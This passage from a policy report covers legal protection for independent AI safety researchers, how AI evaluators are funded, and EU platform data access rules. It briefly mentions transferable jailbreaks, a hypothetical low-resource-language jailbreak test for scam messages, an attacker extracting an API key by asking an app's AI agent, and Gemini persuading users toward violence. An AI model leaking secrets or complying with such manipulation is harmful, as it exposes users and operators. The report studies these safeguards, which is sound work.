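A larger group that included several of the same authors extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). The paper compares AI with software security, where researchers and companies have had decades to agree on how to report a bug. It recommends a standard report that lists the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the people it might harm. It also recommends that companies run disclosure programs that cover more than security and protect the people who report flaws through them.

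Its third idea is a coordination center that would pass each report to everyone affected, since one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. At present, a researcher who finds such a flaw may have to contact each company separately, and one company's promise not to sue doesn't cover tests on another's model. The center would remove the need for separate reports, but the legal risk would remain unless all the companies adopted the same protection.

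HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers research on any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which could include bias. A company that adopts it promises not to sue researchers or report them to the authorities, even for bypassing technical protections. The table compares it with the 2024 proposals.

| | Legal safe harbor (2024) | Technical safe harbor (2024) | HackerOne (2026) |
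|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Company won't sue under the hacking law, copyright law or its terms | Not covered | Company won't sue |
| Closed accounts | Not covered | Appeal, and reinstatement after a mistake | Waives conflicting terms, but doesn't promise reinstatement |
| Publication | After an agreed wait, usually 90 days | Same | No set date; the researcher must report the flaw to the company |
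| Judge of good faith | Not the company alone | Independent reviewers or an open appeals process | No outside judge; researchers should ask the company in unclear cases |

HackerOne's version protects a finding only if the researcher reports it while the company's program is active. Withholding results to demand payment, taking sensitive data, or copying a model to build a competing product may not count as good faith. The main weakness is that there is no outside judge to decide what counts as good faith if the researcher and the company disagree.

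Companies that adopt the statement can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. CyberScoop named no adopters in its report on the launch in January 2026, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered its request for comment. In early 2025 OpenAI paid for reports of flaws through Bugcrowd, a HackerOne competitor, so a researcher who wants to test ChatGPT still has to look at OpenAI's own policy.

### Putting the protection into law

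A company can withdraw a voluntary promise before the next study. Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until the government required it. Stanford HAI therefore recommends that lawmakers require safe harbors if companies don't offer them.

The closest model in Congress is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties first introduced in 2021. Its safe harbor would protect researchers and journalists from liability for collecting certain social media data through scraping, test accounts or volunteers, if they aimed to inform the public and took reasonable care with privacy. Had it been law, it would have helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate against the first part of X's case, and Facebook could not have relied on its terms to threaten the New York University researchers with a lawsuit.

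The bill never became law, and Klyman and colleagues think its wording probably excludes AI services such as OpenAI's API. They proposed covering these services and expanding the Defense Department's bug bounties to pay for reports of unsafe model behavior as well as security flaws. The expanded bounties would be easier to pass because they cost companies nothing, but they would protect only people who test systems the Pentagon uses.

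### Whether bad actors would claim protection

One objection to a legal safe harbor is that a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack could pretend to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what a person does, which a court can examine afterward. A criminal who never reports a flaw they find, or who uses the model's answers to attack someone, wouldn't qualify, and work that was already illegal would stay illegal. Klyman and colleagues add that foreign adversaries will look for flaws whether or not American researchers are allowed to.

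This argument is convincing for lawsuits. A company loses little by promising not to sue people who report flaws responsibly, because it can still sue everyone else.

The case for protecting good-faith research is less convincing for account suspensions than for lawsuits. A court can decide a year later that someone acted in bad faith, but by then the person may have instructions for making a dangerous virus. A company can't tell a careful biologist from a terrorist by reading their first ten questions, and suspending both may be the safest response. Klyman and colleagues write that safety testing adds no safety risks. That goes too far, because criminals can also use a published jailbreak until the company fixes it.

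Longpre and colleagues proposed having universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, which would partly solve this. Each organization would use its own API key and be responsible for any misuse, so the company could trace a problem without vetting every researcher itself. Advance approval makes sense for tests involving biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. For studies of bias, copyright or bad medical advice, a fast appeal after a suspension should be enough, because a bad actor gains little from the extra access.

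### A university team breaks a usage rule

Suppose a professor and two students want to know whether a chatbot that refuses to write scam messages to elderly people in English will write them in Zulu. Researchers have found flaws of this kind in languages with little training data. The company's usage policy prohibits requests for scams.

A university's lawyers may stop a project before it begins because it would break a contract. Stanford HAI points out that a written exemption can help research organizations approve such work. If the company has adopted HackerOne's statement or a similar one, the lawyers have a document to rely on.

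During the tests, *Van Buren* probably protects the team from a hacking claim as long as it uses its own accounts and sees nobody else's data. The Copyright Office's reasoning helps against a claim about digital locks. The Justice Department's policy would help if the flaw counts as a security flaw, which is arguable for scam messages. None of these prevents the company from suspending the accounts. If it does, the students could also lose access for their other projects, and they should appeal instead of borrowing a friend's login. Only a technical safe harbor would require the company to respond seriously to the appeal.

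The team then reports the flaw and waits 90 days. If the company fixes it, publication should be easy. If the company asks for six more months, the team has to decide whether to wait or to publish and risk losing the safe harbor. Because the company has an interest in delay, this decision alone would justify paying for an independent judge of good faith.

When the team publishes, the First Amendment protects true statements about the chatbot, and Breyer's ruling makes it harder for the company to claim lost customers as contract damages. In a California court, an anti-SLAPP motion could end a weak suit early and let the team recover its legal fees. But if the team's headline says that the chatbot "helps scammers" when it helped in only 12 of 2,000 attempts, the company could bring a case like X's against Media Matters. The team might spend years in federal court in Texas before anyone examined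 the 2,000 attempts. Saving every prompt and answer would help the team win, but it would still need money for lawyers.

The company's promise doesn't bind anyone else. A bank whose name appears in the sample messages could complain, and so could another AI company whose chatbot the students tested for comparison. If the company's customers later sue it over scams, either side could subpoena the team's emails. A state attorney general or a congressional committee could demand them too, perhaps to find out why a university was helping people break a company's rules. If another party takes legal action and the researchers ask for help, HackerOne's statement requires the company to say that they worked in good faith, but not to pay for their defense.

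## Who pays for independent work

Besides legal fees, an evaluator has to pay for engineers whom the AI companies would like to hire and for the large amount of computing power that large tests need. The money now comes from donors, governments and the companies being evaluated. Under a fourth model, companies pay into a common pool and someone else chooses their auditor. Nobody has tried that on a large scale in AI, but it worked well when economists tested it on polluting factories in India.

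| Source | Who can cut it | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | The donor | Usually when a grant ends, after one to five years | METR; Stanford's observatory |
| Free model access | The company under evaluation | The same day | METR |
| Fees from the company | The company under evaluation | When the contract ends | Accenture at Anthropic |
| Government contracts | Ministers, agency heads or the legislature | At the next budget, or sooner if the contract allows it | METR's advice to the European AI Office |
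| A levy or pool | The legislature or a court; the companies, if paying is voluntary | Often years for a levy set by law | None of any size in AI |

### Donors

METR's $71 million in commitments came in the six months before August 2026. Its first large grant was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). This was its share of the roughly $38 million that a group of donors gave to a joint project with the think tank RAND.

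METR names a wide range of supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street and the UK AI Security Institute. That should help it survive losing any one of them. But its list gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether one donor provides most of the money.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models, does publish amounts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, which add up to about $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%. (The total leaves out a Schmidt Sciences grant with no stated amount, and the fees that clients paid.)

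By one measure, Epoch's funding is as concentrated as if it came from about 1.1 donors giving equal amounts. Even without the $22.7 million grant it made in October 2026, Coefficient's share would be 92%. All the other listed donors together gave $2.2 million, less than a tenth of that grant, so they could not replace Coefficient if it left.

Epoch's next-largest backer is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gave $600,000 directly. He has also supplied much of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave another $646,000. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, and Coefficient's main donors have also invested in Anthropic. Epoch itself invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It says this gives it more money when its work matters most, but it also means Epoch gains financially when the industry it studies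 does well.

A donor can disappear for reasons unrelated to the work it funds. The charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the center said it would return the money because it morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

Platform research lost foundation money more gradually. In 2019 the Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism, committed nearly $50 million to research on technology and democracy, including $5 million for the University of Washington's center. Craig Newmark gave money to Stanford's observatory the same year. Both funders were helping to start new centers. Start-up grants run out after about five years, and by then election research was under political attack. Private funders also could not replace the grants that the federal government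 canceled in 2025.

Unlike Stanford's team, METR doesn't need a cautious university to raise its money, but it too needs donors to renew their funding. Its donors made their commitments while AI risk was prominent in the news, and they may give less in a year when it gets less coverage.

### What one investigation costs

The Hugging Face investigation shows how quickly $71 million could be spent. The investigators planned to be at OpenAI for two days but stayed for six, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the report noted that OpenAI invited them back twice because the first data they received had gaps.

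METR put the API credits for those six days at about $400,000. In October 2026 it estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million. At that price, its $71 million in commitments would pay for at most seven inquiries. But METR also plans to use the money to study what AI agents can do on their own, track how far AI is speeding up AI research, and test companies' monitoring systems. If it spent half the money on inquiries, it could afford at most three.

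A year earlier, in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main areas of work in 2026. One rigorous inquiry would now cost as much as METR requested for two of those areas for the whole year.

Computing would be a large part of that cost. Over the six days, the investigators used about $67,000 in credits a day. At that rate, two months of working days would cost nearly $3 million. Investigators need so many credits because they use AI to read transcripts that would take people far too long. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that the investigators had relied on the same model responsible for some of the bad behavior. They could have used another company's model, but then OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential records.

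METR's estimate is more than ten times the starting price that Brundage and colleagues gave for their second level of audit. Both estimates could be right, because investigating an accident is a different job from a routine audit. But an evaluator whose budget covers only routine audits would have to raise more money after an accident. A donor might take months to decide, while the company under investigation could pay immediately.

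### Free credits

METR refuses payment from AI companies but uses their free credits for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote earlier that several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating their models. These credits are worth a lot, and a theft in 2026 gave an idea of how much.

METR (2026) reported in August that, in March, a researcher had put an app online that contained a key to METR's account for public models. A bug switched off the login page, and an attacker got the key by asking an AI agent in the app to reveal it. The attacker then used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its own tests use so many tokens and cause so many errors that heavy traffic looked normal. The developer had also granted the credits for free, so METR had no natural limit on spending.

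If METR can lose $600,000 in three weeks without noticing, it has come to rely on a very large gift of credits. The company can end that gift without suing anyone or closing an account. It could lower METR's usage limits, or stop adding credits after an awkward report, and call either a normal business decision.

METR could replace some of this. It works with several companies, so it could use another company's model to write code or read transcripts, but not to find out whether OpenAI's new model is dangerous. It could buy access to models on the market with money it would otherwise spend on other work, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model.

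Donors could pay for some of the computing. In July 2026 Coefficient gave Epoch $600,000 for this, the same amount that METR's attacker used in three weeks. But this only moves the dependence from the company to Coefficient. It would be better if companies owed evaluators a fixed amount of access that they couldn't reduce after a bad report. A contract with one evaluator or a law covering all of them could require this.

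### Evaluators that sell services

Accenture needs free credits much less than METR does, but it has closer business ties to Anthropic than METR has to any AI company. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluation work.

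Anthropic's rule is that an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole easily meets that standard. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion over five years, and even if Accenture received all of it, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

A small share of revenue isn't much protection, though. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. More than half of that was for work other than the audit. Enron mattered far more to the partners in Houston who looked after it than to the firm as a whole, and it was those partners who had to decide whether to challenge its accounts. Faculty's evaluators could find themselves in a similar position if Anthropic became their main client. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it had broken away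 before Enron collapsed.)

After the Enron scandal, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules also prohibit significant business partnerships between auditors and those companies. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would probably break those rules if they applied to AI evaluation. Anthropic can fairly reply that it chose direct payment only because no pooled or government fund exists yet. Accenture can also afford to lose the contract, which a small evaluator with one big client could not.

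Apollo Research sells a monitoring tool, Watcher, as well as evaluations. Its website promotes Watcher alongside its research and its case for embedded evaluators. Product sales could make Apollo less dependent on evaluation fees, but they also give it a reason to find that companies need better monitoring and to stay friendly with potential buyers. The strength of these incentives depends on how much of Apollo's income comes from the AI companies it evaluates.

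Epoch is funded by donations and paid work. Since 2024 it has done projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it says it charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidize its clients. It names these clients and describes the work, but doesn't disclose what they paid.

One of those projects hurt Epoch's reputation. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's role until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a strong score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but admitted that it should have insisted on telling the mathematicians. Nobody showed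 that the score was wrong, but readers couldn't judge it properly without knowing who had paid for the test. Epoch now promises to disclose any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

### Government contracts

A government can pay an evaluator without needing a flattering report about the company. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Epoch has done paid work for that office and for the British government.

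So far, governments have not always paid the full cost of the outside help they rely on. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people. The tests are for a group that works for the European AI Office. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for a six-month project on the same subject. In these cases a charity is helping to pay for a regulator's work, so the regulator's testing depends partly on the charity's next round of grants.

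These are small amounts by METR's standards. Founders Pledge made five grants totaling about $1.2 million, roughly an eighth of the cost of one rigorous inquiry. Cheap work can still be useful. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence, although it refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and reduced Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points.

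Government money also depends on politics. Founders Pledge writes that political support for the UK AI Security Institute has weakened and that what took years to build could disappear quickly. It was explaining why it had funded a campaign to defend Britain's AI safety work, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But the cancellation of American misinformation grants shows that the danger is real. Many government contracts also let the agency end them early, in which case the evaluator is paid for work already done but not for the staff it hired for next year.

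### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s, a court-ordered scheme there has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

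1. The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those repeat checks.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Technicians took independent measurements there too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups.

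Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, so the auditors seem to have known what number they needed. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't.

Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time. They reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules but did not change their reporting at the others. This is strong evidence that the payment system caused the false reports, rather than a lack of skill or a few dishonest people.

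Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest change compared with the normal differences between plants. The worst polluters made the biggest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without repeat checks, because a plant could still have bribed whichever auditor it was assigned. The results still convinced Gujarat to make random assignment part of its regular audit system in 2015.

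### What would work for AI

Paying auditors from a pool would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't require many auditors or agreement about how to measure AI risk. A company that can't reduce an auditor's fee has one less way to punish an unfavorable report.

Random assignment is harder because there are so few auditors. Gujarat had enough firms to cover hundreds of plants. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and many of them specialize. SecureBio, for example, couldn't replace Apollo in a study of how OpenAI trains its models. If three groups could do an investigation but one had an employee discussing a job at the company, only the other two could be in the draw, and the company could probably guess which one would be assigned.

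Even a random draw between two groups would stop the company from always picking the more lenient one. It would do less to free an auditor from worry about offending the company. A Gujarat auditor who offended one plant could expect to be sent to a different one the next year, but an AI auditor would be back at the same company within a year or two and might need the company's free credits for other research in the meantime.

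Repeat checks work well for some AI tests and badly for others. A technician can remeasure the dust from a chimney and expect a similar number, and a second evaluator can likewise rerun test questions or regrade a random sample of transcripts. But Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two competent evaluators could disagree about that risk without either having made a mistake, and a bonus for matching the second opinion would encourage both to give the conventional answer.

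It would therefore make sense to tie payment to accuracy only where someone can check the result. Where no one can, a second team could check whether the first had seen the important records and whether its conclusions followed from them. Repeating one in five inquiries in full would add about 20% to the average cost, or $2 million for each $10 million inquiry. Rechecking a sample of transcripts would cost much less.

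The shortage of auditors limits all of this. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from METR that it and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced". They struggle to build tests fast enough and to do all the assessments that companies and governments request. A pool could not solve the shortage in its first year, because most qualified people already work for AI companies or for the evaluators. If it promised steady work for a decade, more people might train as auditors and more firms might enter the field. The biggest promise of that kind at the moment is from Accenture and Anthropic, and it comes with the business ties that a pool would avoid.

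Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could close a plant. No similar limit exists for most AI risks, and a more honest audit might change little if a company could ignore its findings. The Illinois audit requirement will create some pressure to act on audits from 2028, though it requires companies only to have an audit, not to pass it.

### Pools and levies

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, announced the AI Safety Fund, a voluntary pool that gives grants for safety research and evaluations. It started with a little over $10 million, which would pay for about one rigorous inquiry at METR's price. A common fund like the one proposed in Tech Policy Press would have to be much bigger.

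A voluntary pool makes it harder for a company to punish one evaluator, because its contribution is shared among all of them. But companies can still stop contributing. A company that got a bad report could say the next year that it would rather fund its own safety team, and the others might then ask why they should keep paying. The size of the 2023 fund also suggests how much companies will give when they aren't required to.

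A levy set by law is more secure. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects firms that audit listed companies. Most of its money comes from a fee on the listed companies, based on their size. These companies still choose and pay their own auditors, but the board rechecks a sample of the audits and can punish firms for bad ones.

This might suit AI better than copying Gujarat exactly. The few qualified evaluators could keep their existing relationships with companies, while a levy paid for repeat checks and for a few investigations that no company had chosen. Two rigorous inquiries a year at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would cost at least $120 million. That is less than a third of the accounting board's 2025 budget of about $400 million, but much more than METR or any other donor-funded evaluator could pay.

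A levy can fail too. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and moved its work to the SEC. The plan was dropped only after the Senate's rules adviser decided it didn't belong in that kind of bill. In Europe, large platforms pay a fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to fund enforcement of the Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting them because the European Commission had put the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place for up to a year so the Commission could correct this. An evaluator paid from the levy would therefore have had time to plan, unlike one whose free credits were cut off the same day.

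Congress has also considered having someone other than the reviewed company choose the reviewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could take their business to whichever agency gave the best rating. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan to have an independent board choose the agency for the first rating. The final law only told the SEC to study the plan, and the SEC never adopted it. Banks still choose and pay the agencies. AI companies would have similar reasons to oppose a pool that chose their auditors for them, and they have already promised the White House that they will hire their own auditors.

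## How Europe's data access law has worked for platform research

The platforms that pay the Digital Services Act's supervision fee must also give outside researchers data. This is the largest test of an access mandate in practice, and it covers companies that had closed or restricted the research tools they offered voluntarily. The duty to share public data has applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023. By the fall of 2026 it had led to a fine on X, court orders in Berlin and better access at Meta, but regulators had not approved any requests for internal data.

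The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify. It added Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Reddit had cut off the Pushshift archive three years earlier.

### The two routes in Article 40

Under Article 40(12) of the law, researchers apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see on its platform. The company must provide it "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They may use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children. The law sets no deadline in days, and the company makes the first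 decision on who qualifies.

For internal data, under Article 40(4), a regulator decides. Every EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one with the final say is in the country where the platform has its European base. For most of the biggest platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The process works like this:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the deciding coordinator or to the one at home, which makes an initial assessment and passes it on.
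2. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to check seven criteria. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists them: a research affiliation, independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, a necessary and proportionate request, a purpose connected to systemic risk, and a promise to publish the results for free.
3. If the researcher passes, the coordinator sends the company a "reasoned request" for the data, with a deadline.
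4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to suggest an alternative.
5. The coordinator answers within another 15 days. A briefing by the law firm Matheson, republished by Mondaq, adds that the two sides may go to mediation, and that a company that thinks the researcher should get nothing may have to appeal quickly under Irish law.

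This second route opened only in late October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules under the law, called a delegated act, took effect. The act covers data formats and what companies must publish about the data they hold. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, says researchers could use this route to get internal documents and personalized recommendation histories.

As written, the law removes much of the "independence by permission" that Wagner saw in Meta's election studies. A company can't refuse a request over a research question it dislikes, and only the regulator can end a vetted researcher's access.

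### Applying for public data

Mimizuka and her co-authors studied how the first route worked early on. They collected 180 survey responses through professional associations and research networks, then interviewed 19 researchers between October 2024 and February 2025. The table, based on their figures, shows the status of respondents' applications at the time of the survey.

| Platform | Applied | Accepted | Denied | No decision yet |
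|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Google Search and Maps | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Bing, LinkedIn and Snap | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Of 95 applications, companies had accepted 21, denied 20 and not yet decided 54. The respondents were volunteers, and people with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer. The numbers for each platform are also small. But many applicants had already waited more than a month, and companies often gave no reason for a refusal.

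The interviews explain some of the delay. LinkedIn asked one applicant about 40 questions. Meta at first wanted approval from an ethics board, which many European universities don't have for social science, though it later dropped this. TikTok turned away a publicly funded research institute because it wasn't a university. X rejected a doctoral student who had used its earlier API for similar work on climate debates. Researchers also had to apply again for each new project, which made it hard to respond quickly to new rumors.

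Getting access didn't guarantee usable data. One researcher queried TikTok's API for a politician's videos from September and got 10, then repeated the query and got nine, although the politician's profile showed 12.

Other figures suggest that TikTok now approves a larger share of applicants. The media scholar Axel Bruns reports that TikTok approved about three quarters of applications, while X rejected about three quarters. The survey may have been done when TikTok's approval rate was at its lowest, or TikTok may have later approved many of the 11 applicants who were still waiting for a decision.

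### What the research tools left out

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete the data was by comparing what users saw with what approved researchers could retrieve. They set up two test accounts that followed political content. One scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, before and just after the US election, and the other through TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German election. In more than 200 hours, the accounts collected over 4,000 posts, with all the data the platforms had sent to the browser. Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for the same posts in the platforms' official research tools.

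Researchers could reportedly get about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. For the available posts, TikTok's tool supplied only 17% of the data fields that a browser receives, according to an earlier study in 2023, and Meta's tool supplied 42%, based on a single post. The missing fields seem to include labels for AI-generated content and signs that a platform had limited a post's reach. Many of the others may be useless technical details, and the researchers had to guess what the fields meant from their names.

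The Instagram result is already out of date. Meta had given full access only to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which by itself excluded 49% of the posts in the feed. It lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. With a minimum of 100, only about 2.5% of the posts would be missing for this reason.

The missing quarter of TikTok posts probably has another cause. By March 4, 2025, 23% of the posts were no longer available on TikTok itself, because users had deleted or hidden them or TikTok had removed them. Some had been seen by millions of people. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. A researcher who starts collecting after an election will therefore miss much of what voters saw.

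This loss is harder to fix than a follower limit, because people have good reasons to delete old posts and a permanent research archive would take that choice away. But TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that has disappeared, including posts that TikTok removed for breaking its rules. A protected archive of these removed posts would help researchers without keeping what users chose to delete.

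Two accounts can't show what every user saw, and someone who watched cooking videos might have got different percentages. The method is more valuable than the exact numbers, because outsiders can use it to check a company's data without a second set of figures from the company, which Giglietto needed.

### Requests for internal data

By May 19, 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications for internal data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media and covered subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access.

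Four months later, regulators had still not approved any applications. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarizes a mid-September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to his notes, regulators examined applications closely and asked several rounds of questions before considering approval. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one.

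*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) is a rejected team's account of applying for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, close to the 80-day limit. It failed five of the seven criteria, partly because it said too little about the team's commercial independence and data security. The team was rejected even though two members had taken part in a pilot that discussed how to apply the new rules, so a small nonprofit without a data protection lawyer will probably struggle too.

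Regulators have reason to be strict, because a leak of private messages or viewing histories could hurt many people. Platforms would also use a leak to argue against sharing data, much as Facebook did after Cambridge Analytica. But the regulators' caution in the first year also meant that no platform had yet had to answer a reasoned request, so it is unknown how often companies will invoke trade secrets or how long appeals will take.

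Applicants also have to request specific data without knowing what a company keeps, a problem that *The Great Data Standoff*, by Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues, describes. The academics in Meta's 2020 election project had the same difficulty. Companies are supposed to solve this by publishing catalogues of their data, but Weller found the catalogues so far underdeveloped and superficial.

### The fine on X

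The Commission opened its case against X on December 18, 2023, and fined it €120 million on December 5, 2025, the first fine under the law. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, attributes the fine to X's misleading blue checkmarks, its poor advertising archive, and its handling of researcher access, which accounted for €40 million.

The full decision shows how little effort X had made. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that X had no process for assessing applications in the first five months and approved none. Later it had three part-time employees for the job. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It sometimes left researchers waiting for more than a month while giving them two weeks to answer its own questions. (Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that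 X had also refused, but these details come from X's internal documents and the Commission's findings.)

The decision also settled several arguments about what the law means, at least in the Commission's view:

- Platforms can't charge eligible researchers for public data.
- They can't require a university affiliation for public data or exclude people who live outside the EU.
- A project may collect data from other parts of the world if that helps explain a risk in the EU.
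- A platform's terms can't prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data.

X had offered researchers roughly what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. The €40 million fine is about what X would have earned by selling that access to nearly 800 researchers for a year, so refusing access cost X more than it could plausibly have gained from selling it to researchers. The fine might still be worth paying for a company that expected the research to drive away large advertisers.

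The fine alone didn't give researchers any data. X first had to submit a plan, and on June 15, 2026, the board of national regulators judged it insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The European Commission accepted the plan a month later with some clarifications (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms on scraping. It has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and an outside audit will follow. Researchers may therefore wait more than three years from the opening of the case for access they were entitled to from the start.

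The plan also has gaps. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) points out that X promised "appropriate volumes" of data without saying how much that is. X also agreed not to forbid scraping in its terms, but it could still block scrapers with technical measures, which would leave researchers protected from a contract claim but without posts to study.

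### Two elections in a Berlin court

Researchers can also sue without waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, wanted to study posts on X before the German election of February 23, 2025. It sued on February 4 with the help of the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal organization. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data (Euronews, 2025).

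X never had to hand over the data. After a hearing in May, the court lifted the order because the case lacked the urgency that an injunction requires. But the judges said the group could rely on the Digital Services Act to demand data, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. That finding was useful for the next case, but it came three months after the German election.

The next case concerned the Hungarian election of April 12, 2026. On February 17 the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give the group access to public data through its API, without a quota, until June 30. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes the ruling from the researchers' side. This time the order came almost eight weeks before the vote, early enough for the group to study the campaign if X obeyed promptly.

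Hausfeld, the law firm that represented Democracy Reporting International, stresses in *Data access under the DSA* that the court recognized an individual right to the data. The court also held that German courts could hear the case, although X has its European base in Ireland. A researcher elsewhere can't count on the same result, because the EU's own courts haven't decided whether individuals can enforce the law this way. Suing also takes money and lawyers. The group had support from a specialist law firm and a civil rights organization, which an ordinary doctoral student would not have.

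### Whether American pressure slowed enforcement

Secretary of State Rubio described the fine on X as an attack on American companies and the American people. The visa bans on Breton and four other Europeans came 18 days after the fine. That same month, the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies or charge them fees if the EU continued to treat American ones unfairly.

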